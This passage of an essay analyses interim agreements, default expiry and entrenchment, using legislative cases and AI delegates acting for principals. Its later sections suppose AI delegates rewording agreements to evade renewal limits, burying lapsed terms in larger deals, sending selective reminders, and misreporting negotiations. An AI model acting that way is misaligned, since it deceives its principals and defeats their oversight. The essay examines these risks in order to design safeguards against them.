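| US–China tariff truce | 90 days from May 2025 | Renewals to January 2027, no fuller agreement so far | No |

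Parties that agree to a freeze might never finish the full agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full agreement is worth 100 to each of two governments and a lasting freeze is worth 80. Getting the full agreement through parliament takes time and political support that each government values at 30. Without a freeze, finishing would be worthwhile because each would gain 100. With a freeze in place, finishing adds only 20, which is less than the 30 it takes, so neither tries.

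On those numbers, the governments are right to stop at the freeze, because it leaves them with 80 instead of 70. The objection is stronger if the 30 reflects only the discomfort of politicians who would have to defend the deal in public, because the public then loses 20 to spare them that discomfort. It is also stronger if the freeze loses value over time, as the limits on missile launchers did when the number of warheads grew.

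The tariff truce has the same weakness as SALT I, because it freezes only what it lists. The United States introduced new licence rules for advanced AI chips in November 2026, during the truce. According to the German investors' article *US-China nach dem APEC-Gipfel* (2026), it has also charged a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods since July under a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act. It switched laws because the Supreme Court had overturned the emergency tariffs in February. So part of what the United States suspended in the truce was a tariff the president had no power to impose. China extended its side of the truce in November but warned that it might adjust its own tariffs in response, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026).

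Some analysts think China gains more from the delay. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, as saying that Beijing's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Each side can see at once whether the other has kept a tariff suspended, but a promise to buy crops over a year is harder to judge, which gives the parties something to argue about at every renewal.

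Congress has not voted on the truce, but it did not vote on the emergency tariffs either, so the truce took no decision away from Congress that the president had not already taken from it.

### An interim agreement in an hour

This invented example shows how two AI delegates might use the device. There seems to be no published test of anything like it.

Two farming cooperatives draw water from the same underground source. Their delegates finish a 140-page agreement on sharing it for ten years, and the members need three weeks to read it and vote. If farmers rush to fill their reservoirs in the meantime, they could waste much of the water.

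In the spring, each cooperative's board had given its delegate a one-page authority. The delegate may promise not to start or increase something for up to 30 days a year, may share meter readings, and may put at most €5,000 at risk. By ten past ten, the delegates have written an interim agreement:

- Until noon on 28 June, neither cooperative drills a well or pumps more in a day than its average for the same dates over the last three years.
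- Each sends its meter readings to the other every evening.
- If one pumps too much, the other may pump the same extra amount. Neither can owe the other more than €5,000 in total.
- Either may leave with two days' notice, without giving a reason.
- Neither may use this agreement as evidence of how much water it is entitled to.

An ordinary computer program, not an AI model, checks whether the length, the sum and the kinds of promise are within each board's authority. Both boards receive the page, not their delegates' summaries. The limit takes effect at eleven. Board members can read the page in two minutes, and if today is Sunday, any member who dislikes the limit can end it by Tuesday.

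If the delegates had frozen pumping at its current level instead of its three-year average, each cooperative would have had a reason to pump hard before the talks ended. The average is still unfair to a cooperative that has planted a thirstier crop this year. That cooperative might accept the unfairness for three weeks but not for three years. Daily readings help each side notice a breach before the other gains much from it, which is the condition for keeping a standstill.

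The page must not contain:

- automatic renewal, or any power for the delegates to extend or amend it on their own;
- a rule that a cooperative approves the main agreement if it fails to answer;
- a penalty for voting against the main agreement, or a promise by the board to recommend it;
- steps that nobody can undo, such as sealing a well, handing over members' financial records or paying money that the other side can spend;
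- a decision on a disputed point, such as who owns the water;
- debts or duties that continue after the end date, except for settling a breach within the €5,000;
- promises to outsiders, who might rely on them after the vote fails.

Even a page without any of these terms could become permanent if the delegates signed a new one every three weeks. The boards prevent this by limiting the delegates to 30 days in total each year. If a ballot runs late, the delegates can add nine days at most. After that, both cooperatives are free to pump as much as they like unless their members or boards agree to a further limit.

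## What should happen if nobody approves in time?

The water limit between the two cooperatives ends at noon on 28 June even if the boards do nothing. Under this rule, called *default expiry*, an arrangement ends unless the principal approves it. The alternative is to treat silence as consent, so the arrangement continues unless somebody objects in time.

Whether silence counts as consent or lets the arrangement expire makes no difference if the principal reads everything and answers promptly. It matters when the principal is busy, divided or confused. If silence counts as consent, people who dislike the arrangement have to find the time, win the argument and gather the votes to end it. If the arrangement expires by default, its supporters have to do that work to keep it. They usually include whoever negotiated it, so they know the terms and have a reason to explain them.

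The British Parliament uses both rules. Ministers can make detailed regulations themselves, and most of these stay in force unless either House votes to annul them within 40 days. Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* explains that if neither does, Parliament counts as having consented. Regulations of this kind made up 65% of those ministers laid before Parliament in the 2019–21 session. A smaller group lapses without a vote to approve it.

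### How long should the trial run?

When an arrangement starts before approval, its end date also sets how long the principal has to study it. On average, a review after the start saves a share *c* × *r* of a bad deal's loss, where *c* is the chance that the review catches the deal and *r* is the share of the loss that can then be recovered. As time passes, *c* rises because reviewers learn more, but *r* falls because the arrangement becomes harder to undo.

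Suppose that after *t* days

*c* = 0.8(1 − e^(−*t*/*a*)) and *r* = e^(−*t*/*b*)

These curves are invented for illustration. Reviewers never catch more than 80% of bad deals, and after *a* days they have reached about 63% of that ceiling. After *b* days, a party that stops can still recover about 37% of the loss. The product *c* × *r* peaks when one more day of study adds exactly as much as one more day of running takes away, which happens at

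*t* = *a* × ln(1 + *b*/*a*)

If *a* is 10 days and *b* is 100, the best length is 24 days. The table's last column uses the earlier example, in which 95 out of every 100 deals are good and a bad one loses 500.

| Length of trial | Catch rate | Recovery share | *c* × *r* | Average value of a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 77.5 |
| 10 days | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 81.4 |
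| 24 days | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 84.3 |
| 40 days | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 83.2 |
| 90 days | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 78.1 |

After five days, the principal can still undo almost everything, but hardly anyone understands the deal yet. After 90 days, the reviewers have learned all they ever will, but they can recover only two-fifths of the loss. Any length from 16 to 35 days comes within 5% of the best result, so the exact date does not matter much.

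The best value of *c* × *r* depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*. A principal who learns twice as fast therefore gains the same amount as one whose deal takes twice as long to become hard to undo, but the first should end the trial after 15 days and the second after 30.

Some deals become hard to undo too quickly for any end date to help. If *b* is also 10 days, the best trial lasts a week and *c* × *r* is only 0.20. The parties would then often do better to get approval before starting, or to begin with a smaller agreement.

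The formula also assumes that reviewers start on the first day. If they review a 24-day trial only in its last five days, they catch no more than they would in a five-day trial but can undo less, and *c* × *r* falls to 0.25. A principal who always reviews just before the deadline should choose a short trial.

### Good deals that lapse unread

An expiry date also ends good deals that nobody gets round to reading. In the example, a deal that continues unread is worth 70 on average. Suppose instead that unread deals lapse after 24 days, and that a good deal then brings nothing while a bad one loses about 107 instead of 500, because stopping recovers 79% of the loss. The average is a loss of about 5.

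If nobody reads anything when silence counts as consent, default expiry is the better rule only if the expiry date prompts a proper review at least 84% of the time, which is a demanding condition. Letting silence renew a phone contract is reasonable because most renewals are harmless and a bad one costs little.

The result reverses when a bad deal loses 3,000. Deals that continue unread then lose 55 on average, while deals that lapse unread lose 32, so expiry is better even if the principal never answers.

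### Laws that lapse without a vote

Several countries let a government make law at once and require the legislature to approve it afterwards.

| | UK: urgent public health regulations | Italy: decree-laws | India: ordinances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the measure ends without approval | After 28 days | After 60 days | Six weeks after the legislature next meets |
| What happens to its earlier effects | They stand | They fall as if the decree had never existed, unless Parliament saves them by law | Courts have had to decide |
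| Can the government issue it again? | Yes | Only on new urgent grounds or with substantially different content | The Supreme Court ruled against this in 2017 |

The British rule comes from the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984*. A minister who declares a matter urgent can make regulations immediately, but they end on the day either House votes them down. The 28-day limit for approval excludes any period when both Houses are away for more than four days. The Hansard Society calculated in *What may happen in the House of Commons* that Covid rules made on 13 December 2021 would need approval by 28 January, 46 days later.

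This kind of law-making was rare before the pandemic. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Response to Call for Evidence on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* counts two such instruments across all subjects in 2017 and four in 2018, then 100 under the 1984 Act alone between February 2020 and February 2022. Scotland has its own version, and its use rose from one or two instruments a year to more than 120 in about two years, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Inquiry into the use of the made affirmative procedure during the coronavirus* (2022).

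Approval often came too late to affect much. On 24 July 2020, the Lords debated rules for England that ministers had laid before Parliament on 3 July. Lord Liddle called this "government diktat", though he accepted that an emergency justified some of it (Parallel Parliament, *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (No. 2) (England) Regulations 2020 Debate*, 2020). According to the Lords committee, ministers had often amended an instrument several times before Parliament debated it, so members were voting on rules that had already changed.

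Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) covers 118 pandemic instruments that needed approval after they were made. It mentions none that either House voted down and only one that lapsed, an instrument on self-isolation. It lapsed because nobody had scheduled the vote, which was described as a "clerical oversight", and the government then made new regulations.

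Parliament may have approved these rules because it agreed with them, and ministers may have avoided proposing any that they expected to lose. The Lords committee itself thought speed was often necessary. Still, the record contains little evidence that the deadline led Parliament to refuse anything.

### Italy's decrees that kept coming back

Under Article 77 of the Italian constitution, the government can issue a decree-law in an extraordinary emergency. It must send the decree to Parliament the same day, and Parliament has 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law.

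| Period | Decree-laws that Parliament did not convert |
| --- | --- |
| 1948–1972 | 1–5% |
| 1972–1976 | 12.5% |
| 1979–1980 | about 55% |
| 1987–1996 | 60–75% |
| 2013–2018 | 17% |
| 2018–2022 | 28% |
| October 2022 to October 2025 | 11% of those decided |

The figures up to 1996 come from Domenicali's *La decadenza dei decreti-legge nella prassi* (2021), and the later ones from Di Costanzo's counts in *La produzione legislativa nella XIX legislatura* (2025).

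As Domenicali explains, Italian governments had started to reissue the same decree before its 60 days ran out. Each new decree also validated whatever people had done under the last one. If Parliament wanted a change, the government wrote it into the next version, so the two slowly negotiated over a law that was already in force. A high lapse rate, like the one at the peak, can therefore occur even when the rules stay in force and Parliament has not rejected them.

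The Constitutional Court ended this practice in 1996. A magistrate in Macerata was trying a woman for moving and storing other firms' waste without a permit, and a clause in the latest decree exempted some conduct of this kind from punishment. An unbroken series of decrees had kept the clause in force since January 1994.

In Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 360/1996* (1996), the judges gave three reasons for striking down the reissue of a decree. Reissuing postpones a deadline that the constitution makes absolute. It also relies on the same emergency repeatedly, which contradicts the requirement that the emergency be extraordinary. Finally, people come to expect that Parliament will validate the whole chain of decrees, so the threat of losing their effects retroactively no longer restrains the government. A new decree on the same subject is lawful only if its content is substantially different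 or a new emergency has arisen, and Parliament's delay over the old decree does not count as a new emergency.

The judgment stopped plain reissue, so governments instead let one decree lapse and have Parliament insert its contents into the law converting another. Italian politicians call these "Minotaur" decrees. Between January 2020 and November 2021, governments issued 80 decree-laws, and Parliament did not convert 26 of them. According to Domenicali's count, other laws preserved the contents of all 26.

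President Sergio Mattarella warned in July 2021 that such mergers should happen only in exceptional cases. The Constitutional Court also bars Parliament from adding provisions to a conversion law that are unrelated to the original decree, according to its *Relazione annuale 2025*.

Fewer decrees have lapsed since 2022, which Di Costanzo thinks may reflect better planning. But in 54 cases, the government tied a decree to a confidence vote, so members of its majority could not reject the decree without bringing down the government. Parliament still changed the text of 88 of the 95 decrees it approved. The deadline seems to give Italian legislators more power to amend than to refuse.

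### India's reissued ordinances

India's central government and its states can legislate by ordinance while the legislature is not sitting. Because the legislature must meet at least every six months, an ordinance can last about seven and a half months without a vote.

In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled against the state of Bihar for reissuing its ordinances, and observed that the central government had never done so. PRS Legislative Research's *The ordinance route is bad, repromulgation worse* reports that the central government later began reissuing ordinances too. The government issued an ordinance on securities three times in 2013 and 2014. It issued another, on land acquisition, in December 2014 and reissued it in April and May 2015.

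A seven-judge bench returned to the question in January 2017 and called reissue a fraud on the constitution, but Justice Madan Lokur disagreed. He wrote in the Supreme Court of India's *Krishna Kumar Singh & Anr. v. State of Bihar & Ors* (2017) that reissuing an ordinance is not a fraud in itself. He thought circumstances could require it, as long as the governor did not do it mechanically, according to Firstpost's *Supreme Court holds repromulgation of ordinances impermissible, terms fraud on the constitution*. His view is close to the Italian court's exception for new emergencies.

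The 2017 case concerned a series of ordinances on private Sanskrit schools that Bihar issued between 1989 and 1992. The state government never put any of them before the legislature. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Re-promulgation of Ordinances*, two Supreme Court judges agreed in 1998 that every ordinance after the first was invalid but disagreed about the first, and the case then went to larger and larger benches. The final ruling came about 25 years after the last ordinance. A ban on reissue that people can enforce only in court gives them little protection while they wait for a ruling.

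### When the lapse does the damage

Bihar let the last of those ordinances lapse, and the schools' staff went to court for their salaries, according to Manupatra Academy, a legal education site. The staff had done nothing wrong and had no say in whether the ordinance continued. Default expiry protects the principal from a bad arrangement, but it can also create a *cliff edge*, where people who relied on a good one lose pay, supplies or legal cover overnight.

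According to *The Decree-Law in the Pandemic Period*, a 1926 Italian law allowed two years to convert a decree into law, and a decree that lapsed lost its force only for the future. The drafters of the post-war constitution wanted a stronger deterrent, so they made lapsed decrees lose their force retroactively. One of them, Codacci Pisanelli, objected in 1947 that Parliament would always convert decrees to avoid the practical trouble this would cause.

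He was largely right about the motive. Parliament let many decrees lapse, but it almost always passed a clause preserving what people had done under them, so the harsh rule rarely took effect.

His objection applies to any agreement with an end date. If a lapse would hurt the principal, it works like the nurse's break fee, because it gives her a reason to approve a bad deal. The more the lapse would hurt, the less her approval shows about whether she wanted the deal.

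A softer lapse would also make it harder for the party that suffers less from it to use the deadline against the other. Suppose continuing an arrangement is worth 100 to each of two companies. If it lapses, one will lose 60 because it has built its plans around the arrangement, and the other will lose nothing. Together they are 260 better off if the arrangement continues than if it lapses.

If the second company stalls until the last week, it can ask for new terms. If they split the 260 evenly, the second company ends up with 130 and the first with 70, so the second gains 30 by stalling.

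### Making the edge less steep

A *graduated wind-down* ends an arrangement in steps. After the end date, the parties take on nothing new but finish what they have started within a fixed time. For example, two companies sharing a warehouse might stop accepting deliveries on that date and take ten days to clear the shelves.

If this cuts the first company's loss from 60 to 20, the other company gains only 10 by stalling. The drawback is that a bad deal also runs longer. In the example with a 24-day trial, ten more days at full strength would lower the average value of a deal by about 1.4. A real wind-down would lower it by less because activity shrinks over time. A principal who votes no should still be able to stop the deal at once.

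The parties can also allow a *single renewal*. If a ballot runs late or the principal has been ill, the principal can extend the trial once, to a final date. This helps people who have not had time to look at the deal. Another 24 days raise *c* × *r* from 0.25 to 0.47 for reviewers who started five days before the end of a 24-day trial, but lower it from 0.57 to 0.49 for those who started on the first day. So the principal should have to give a reason for renewing.

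Renewal becomes routine when there is no cap on the number of renewals. In the Australian state of Tasmania, a public health emergency can last at most 12 weeks, so the government extended its Covid emergency repeatedly, according to Hobart Community Legal Service's *Laws Brought in Under the Public Health Act*. Similarly, English magistrates can order someone into quarantine for at most 28 days, and each extension needs a fresh order, but there is no limit on the number of extensions.

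Another approach is to make later extensions harder to get. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A simple majority can approve the first extension, but any later one needs the votes of 60% of the members.

The higher bar prevents a government from repeatedly renewing a measure with the same narrow majority. It also lets 41% of the members end a measure that most of them support, which gives more power to anyone who gains from a lapse. It is therefore safest where a lapse does little harm or when combined with a wind-down.

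Requests for extensions should also come early. In March 2022, the British government extended some temporary pandemic rules for courts and sick pay by six months, one day after showing the regulations to Parliament. The Lords committee was not convinced by the claim of urgency, since ministers had known the expiry date well in advance. A rule that any request to extend must reach the principal a week before the end would prevent this kind of surprise. For new measures, the Scottish Parliament inquiry similarly asked ministers to publish their test of urgency and justify each use in writing before the measure took effect.

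### Agents that can reissue a deal overnight

Nobody appears to have tested default expiry with AI delegates, but the Italian and Indian record suggests that it might fail through repeated renewal. A government needs a meeting of ministers to reissue a decree, whereas two delegates could renew a lapsed agreement every midnight for years with almost no effort. The Italian court could not review the chain of decrees until a prosecution in Macerata gave it the occasion, and most private principals would have no similar occasion to review a chain of renewals.

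The limit should depend on what an agreement does, because an AI delegate could get around a ban on signing the same text twice by rewording the agreement in seconds. An ordinary program could count the days on which the principal has been bound to the same counterparty over the same subject, as the cooperatives' 30-day allowance does, and block further agreements between them on that subject once the allowance is used up.

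A delegate could also copy the Minotaur decrees and place a lapsed term inside a larger agreement the principal is likely to approve. The page the principal reads should therefore list every term that lapsed or the principal refused in the past year.

Someone also has to ask the principal to decide, or good arrangements will end the way the British self-isolation rules did. The delegate that negotiated a deal is the wrong choice, because it could send three reminders about the deals it recommends and none about the others. A calendar program that sends the same two messages for every deal, on the tenth and twentieth days, would be better.

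## Is approval still a choice once the agreement is running?

A reminder on the twentieth day helps only if the principal can still say no. Suppose the nurse's agent starts her lease at once, and she has until the end of the month to cancel it. By the twentieth day she has given up her old flat, moved her furniture and paid for curtains. She now thinks the rent is too high and would have turned the flat down if the agent had asked first. But she can't face moving twice in a month, so she approves.

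*Entrenchment* is the growing cost of ending an arrangement, or the growing reluctance to end it, because it is already running. The argument that it makes later approval worthless has four steps:

1. When an agreement starts, people come to depend on it. They hire staff, sign other contracts and spend money they can't get back.
2. Ending the agreement then hurts those people, and it doesn't put everyone back where they were.
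3. A reviewer who first sees the agreement at that point compares continuing with stopping. She no longer asks whether it was worth starting.
4. The people who would lose from stopping are easy to find and quick to complain, so she nearly always approves.

If all four are true, whoever started the agreement made the decision and the later approval is a formality.

Some governments may be counting on early application to make approval harder to refuse. In *First report on the provisional application of treaties*, written for the International Law Commission, Gómez Robledo (2013) lists reasons why states apply treaties early, including to stop the parties from having second thoughts during ratification and to give them an incentive to ratify. He also reports the criticism that an early start can be a "subterfuge" for getting round a legislature that would never approve. His example is the 1977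 sea boundary agreement between the United States and Cuba. The two governments had extended its provisional application at least four times by the end of 1985.

### What a reluctant reviewer costs

In the earlier example, starting now and reviewing later was worth 82 on average. The reviewer caught four bad deals in five, and stopping one recovered 60% of its loss. Suppose she catches only three in ten because she is reluctant to end a deal that is already running. Starting now is then worth

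95 − 25 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) = 74.5

Signing without review is worth 70, so the review adds 4.5 instead of 12. The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the actual drop.

The nurse would still do better to start at once than to wait eight hours, which was worth 71.4. But entrenchment strengthens the case for approval first. The longest wait that pays doubles from 3.2 hours to 6.5. For a deal that could lose 3,000, it decides the matter:

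| Catch rate once the deal is running | Value of starting now if a bad deal loses 500 | Value of starting now if a bad deal loses 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 82 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 79 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 74.5 | −28 |
| 0 | 70 | −55 |

A principal who assumes she will review a running deal as strictly as a proposed one would start the riskier deal and lose as a result.

The recovery share in the formula already accounts for the harm of stopping. If moving again would cost the nurse more than she would save in rent, she is right to stay on the twentieth day, even if the lease began badly. The catch rate falls only when she approves a lease she would be better off ending.

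### Where the argument is weak

The first step is true of some agreements but hardly of others. For example, a landlord who holds a flat for eight hours has not hired anyone. A running agreement also creates opponents. For example, a farmer may ignore a trade deal until the cheaper imports arrive. And money already spent is no reason to continue, since the nurse has paid for the curtains whether she stays or leaves.

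The second step is usually right, but the parties can limit the harm in advance, for instance with a wind-down.

The third step describes the reviewer correctly, but it is unfair to blame her. On the twentieth day, she can only continue the deal or stop it. The delegate deserves the criticism because it created the loss that stopping would now cause, and that loss is now a reason to continue the delegate's own deal. The reviewer can still ask whether the deal was worth starting when she decides how much authority to give the delegate next time.

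The fourth step is a claim about how people behave, and a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If 95 deals in 100 are good, a perfect reviewer approves 95. For the same reason, the British Parliament's record of approving nearly all the pandemic rules is weak evidence either way. Cases where somebody did refuse are more useful, because they show what it takes to refuse.

### Ten days of an agreement on bank data

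SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries the messages that banks send each other about payments. After September 2001, the US Treasury used legal orders to obtain some of these messages and search them for terrorist financing. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in the United States, but from January 2010 it stored messages sent within Europe only in Europe. The United States asked the EU for an agreement that would keep the data available to the Treasury.

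The member states' governments approved an interim agreement in the Council on 30 November 2009. The next day, the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the right to refuse such agreements. The interim agreement started on 1 February 2010, before Parliament had voted, and was due to end by 31 October. According to Parltrack, a website that copies Parliament's records, the Council warned of an "important security gap" without the agreement and said Parliament needed full information at every stage in future.

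Parliament voted 305 to 290 against postponing the vote, according to Greens/EFA, one of its political groups. On 11 February, Parliament refused its consent by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions (European Parliament, *EU/USA agreement*, 2010). Eleven days later, the Council approved a letter to Washington ending the agreement.

In an email that morning, published by The Black Vault (2016), the American diplomat Philip Gordon blamed the refusal on real hostility to the agreement combined with Parliament's irritation at feeling "cut out of the process". If he was right, the early start helped to cause the refusal.

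The case is weaker evidence against entrenchment than it looks, because the agreement had taken effect only on paper. Data sharing had been suspended since January, according to the White House's *Statement by the President on the U.S.-European Union Agreement* (2010). Swift (2010) announced on the day of the vote that the refusal changed nothing for the company. Parliament prolonged an existing gap in data sharing, and nobody had yet built anything on the agreement.

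The gap probably did some harm. The White House credited the programme with more than 1,550 leads for EU countries since 2001, so investigators may have missed leads in the first half of 2010. But Parliament got a better agreement in return. It negotiated further safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *In decision hailed by US President, Parliament approves Swift II* (2010), and approved the new text on 8 July by 484 votes to 109.

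### Nine months of fishing off Morocco

The EU had paid Morocco since 2007 to let European boats fish in Moroccan waters and off Western Sahara, a disputed territory. When the four-year arrangement ran out in February 2011, the European Commission negotiated one more year for €36.1 million. The extension started on 28 February without the European Parliament's consent.

Carl Haglund, a Finnish member of Parliament's fisheries committee, recommended refusing the extension in a draft report, reposted in Western Sahara Resource Watch's *Fisheries rapporteur recommends end to EU-Morocco fish pact* (2011). He relied on an outside evaluation of the first four years. Each euro the EU had paid had produced 65 cents of added value for the EU, and five of the 11 stocks of bottom-dwelling fish appeared overfished. Haglund also complained that the file reached Parliament three months after the extension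 had started, and that he had to wait until July for an English translation of the evaluation.

Haglund's own committee overruled him and approved the extension by 12 votes to 8, with Spanish and French members pushing hardest for it, according to Agence Europe's *Fisheries committee backs extension of EU-Morocco agreement* (2011). Parliament's budget and development committees sided with Haglund.

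On 14 December, the full Parliament refused consent by 326 votes to 296, with 58 abstentions (European Parliament, *EC/Morocco Fisheries Partnership Agreement*, 2011). The extension would have passed if 16 members had voted for it instead of against it. Vogel (2011) reported that more than 100 Spanish boats lost their access, and the Council authorised the notice to Morocco within a week.

Parliament ended this agreement even though people depended on it, but only about ten weeks of the year were left. Haglund had given this as a reason to refuse, since the boats had already done most of their fishing and their owners had had time to prepare. The late timing also meant that refusing saved very little of the money or the fish. In the example, starting now is worth 74 with a strict reviewer who catches four bad deals in five but can recover only a fifth of the loss. That is slightly less than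 the 74.5 with the reluctant reviewer who could recover three-fifths.

The refusal had more effect on the next agreement. In December 2013, Parliament approved a new four-year deal by 310 votes to 204, and the Spanish member who recommended it thought it met Parliament's earlier concerns.

Both refusals were easier than most would be. The agreements had short, fixed terms, and the EU could end either with a single notice. Refusing also left room for a better deal on the same subject. Parliament as a whole had less at stake in the fishing than the Spanish and French members who had pressed for approval in committee. Its power to refuse was also new, and it wanted others to notice. According to World Fishing, Haglund told the chamber that the vote should be seen as "us taking ourselves seriously". A reviewer who has held the same power for thirty years may use it less readily.

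### A Dutch no that became a yes

In 2016, the Netherlands held a referendum on the EU's Association Agreement with Ukraine, a wide-ranging deal on trade and politics. By then every other member state had ratified it. Its political part had been in effect since November 2014 and its trade part since January 2016, according to OSW's *The Dutch have rejected the EU Association Agreement with Ukraine* (2016).

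On 6 April, 61.0% voted against and 38.2% in favour (van Holsteyn and Louwerse, *The Dutch 2016 Referendum*). Turnout was just above the 30% that the law required, so about one in five eligible voters voted no. The result was advisory and obliged the government only to reconsider, according to the Electoral Council's *Results of the referendum on the Association Agreement with the Ukraine* (2016).

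The agreement kept running while the Dutch government reconsidered. Prime Minister Mark Rutte asked the other member states to guarantee that ratification would not lead to EU membership for Ukraine, according to RFE/RL's *Netherlands, EU Reach Deal On Ukraine Association Agreement* (2016). In December, the 28 leaders adopted a decision setting out what the agreement did and did not involve, which Rutte called legally binding. The Dutch parliament endorsed the decision in February 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Agreement between the Netherlands and the European Union on EU-Ukraine Association Agreement* (2016), and the Netherlands ratified the agreement.

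The no vote gained something for voters who feared Ukrainian membership but nothing for those who wanted no agreement at all. Van Holsteyn and Louwerse point out that some opponents of the European project read the result as a vote against the EU in general, and no assurance about Ukraine would have answered that objection.

The entrenchment argument explains this outcome fairly well, but it isn't the only explanation. Twenty-seven other countries had ratified, the Dutch parliament had already approved the agreement, and the European Council's president, Donald Tusk, said Europe's "geopolitical standing and credibility" were at stake. The Dutch government would have found it hard to refuse even if no part of the agreement had taken effect.

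### Does consent have to come first?

Even a reviewer who refuses freely is deciding about something others began. Some people think this can never be proper consent, because consenting to an agreement means being one of its authors. Suppose the nurse comes home to find that her agent has moved her belongings into a flat it correctly predicted she would love. She may be delighted and stay for ten years, but she has only chosen not to leave, which is different from choosing her home. Before the move she could have compared the flat with any other, or stayed where she was. Her agent reduced those options to keeping the flat or leaving it. Nobody asked her about the days she has already spent there, and her answer now can't change them.

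Legislatures also object to losing power, because a government that can bind its citizens before asking the legislature leaves it to correct decisions instead of making them. The European Parliament took this view after the Morocco vote. In a separate resolution, passed by 544 votes to 123, it said it expected the Commission to negotiate early enough to avoid provisional application in future. The EU's custom of getting Parliament's consent before a trade agreement starts, which it followed for Canada and broke for Mercosur, reflects the same idea.

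Others think it is enough that people can still refuse. Almost nobody wrote the rules they live under. The Dutch voters of 2016 had not written their constitution, and a new member of a union accepts a pay agreement that others negotiated. On this view, such arrangements are people's own because they can change or leave them.

People who approve an agreement before it starts can also be poorly informed. Haglund could judge by four years of results that did not exist when the fishing began. Approval in advance may also leave people with less control, because a party can often end provisional application with one notice, while a ratified treaty may bind it for years. The EU was provisionally applying a fisheries agreement with Guinea when, on 28 September 2009, government forces there fired on a protesting crowd and killed more than 150 people. The Council of the European Union responded by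 ending the agreement by notice.

The two sides would disagree much less if people could easily undo an agreement by refusing it. If the nurse could instantly return to her old flat with everything as it was, supporters of the first view could object only to the days in between. Some would still object because they value being asked for its own sake, and an exit clause doesn't address that. The second view depends on the factual claim that people would use their power to refuse when they should. If entrenchment cuts the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.3, that claim is mostly false.

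A principal can consent to the trial beforehand and to the agreement afterwards. The two cooperatives' boards did this when they wrote down in spring what their delegates could start in June. The boards set the limits, though not the terms. This answers the first view only to the extent that the boards could foresee how their delegates would use the permission. General permission to start anything reversible would leave nearly every choice to the delegate.

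### Keeping refusal usable

Before an agreement starts, the principal should know how to leave it and what leaving will cost. That cost has to be well below what stopping a bad deal saves. The delegates could write into the text what each side would owe for leaving on the first, tenth and twentieth day. If the real cost rises above the agreed figure, the principal should be asked that day whether to approve the agreement, instead of at the end of the trial. A fixed end date also helps. Gómez Robledo gives the example of a 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining, whose provisional application would end on 16 November 1998 unless enough states had consented by then.

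The reviewer should not depend on the deal. If a company's sales department earns bonuses from a supplier contract, somebody else should decide whether to keep the contract. The reviewer should still hear from the department, since people who rely on an arrangement often know the most about it. This condition is harder for a private person to meet. The nurse can't ask a stranger to decide where she lives, but she can decide before she gives notice on her old flat, while she still has somewhere else to go.

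The nurse also needs information that doesn't come only from the agent that made the deal. The Commission negotiated the extension of the Morocco agreement, yet the evaluation it ordered was damning. In the bank-data case, the Council had signed the agreement and also warned Parliament about the security gap. Pan and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes misreport negotiations to their users, and an agent could just as easily misreport the cost of leaving. The nurse's agent could send her the lease itself and her bank statements. A second agent that hasn't seen the first one's summary could estimate what leaving would cost her. If both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so the second estimate is worth less than an independent person's.

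Finally, somebody should count the refusals. If five deals in 100 are bad and the reviewer catches four of them, she should refuse about four in every 100. Twenty approvals in a row mean little, because she would produce such a run 44% of the time. She would approve 100 in a row less than 2% of the time, while a reviewer who catches only three bad deals in ten would approve 100 in a row 22% of the time.

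A principal may approve a long run of deals because she is reluctant to stop running agreements. But the deals may also be better than she assumed, or the delegate may have learned what she refuses and stopped proposing it. A company could test for reluctance by mixing 20 bad deals, made up for the test and binding on no one, into the ones its reviewer sees. Ten would appear as proposals and ten as agreements that had been running for three weeks but were still worth stopping. If she rejected eight of the proposals but stopped only three of the running agreements, the company would know that it could not rely on her to stop what its agents had started. People who really depended on an agreement would put more pressure on her than invented ones, so the true gap might be wider. There seems to be no published test of this kind, with or without AI agents.
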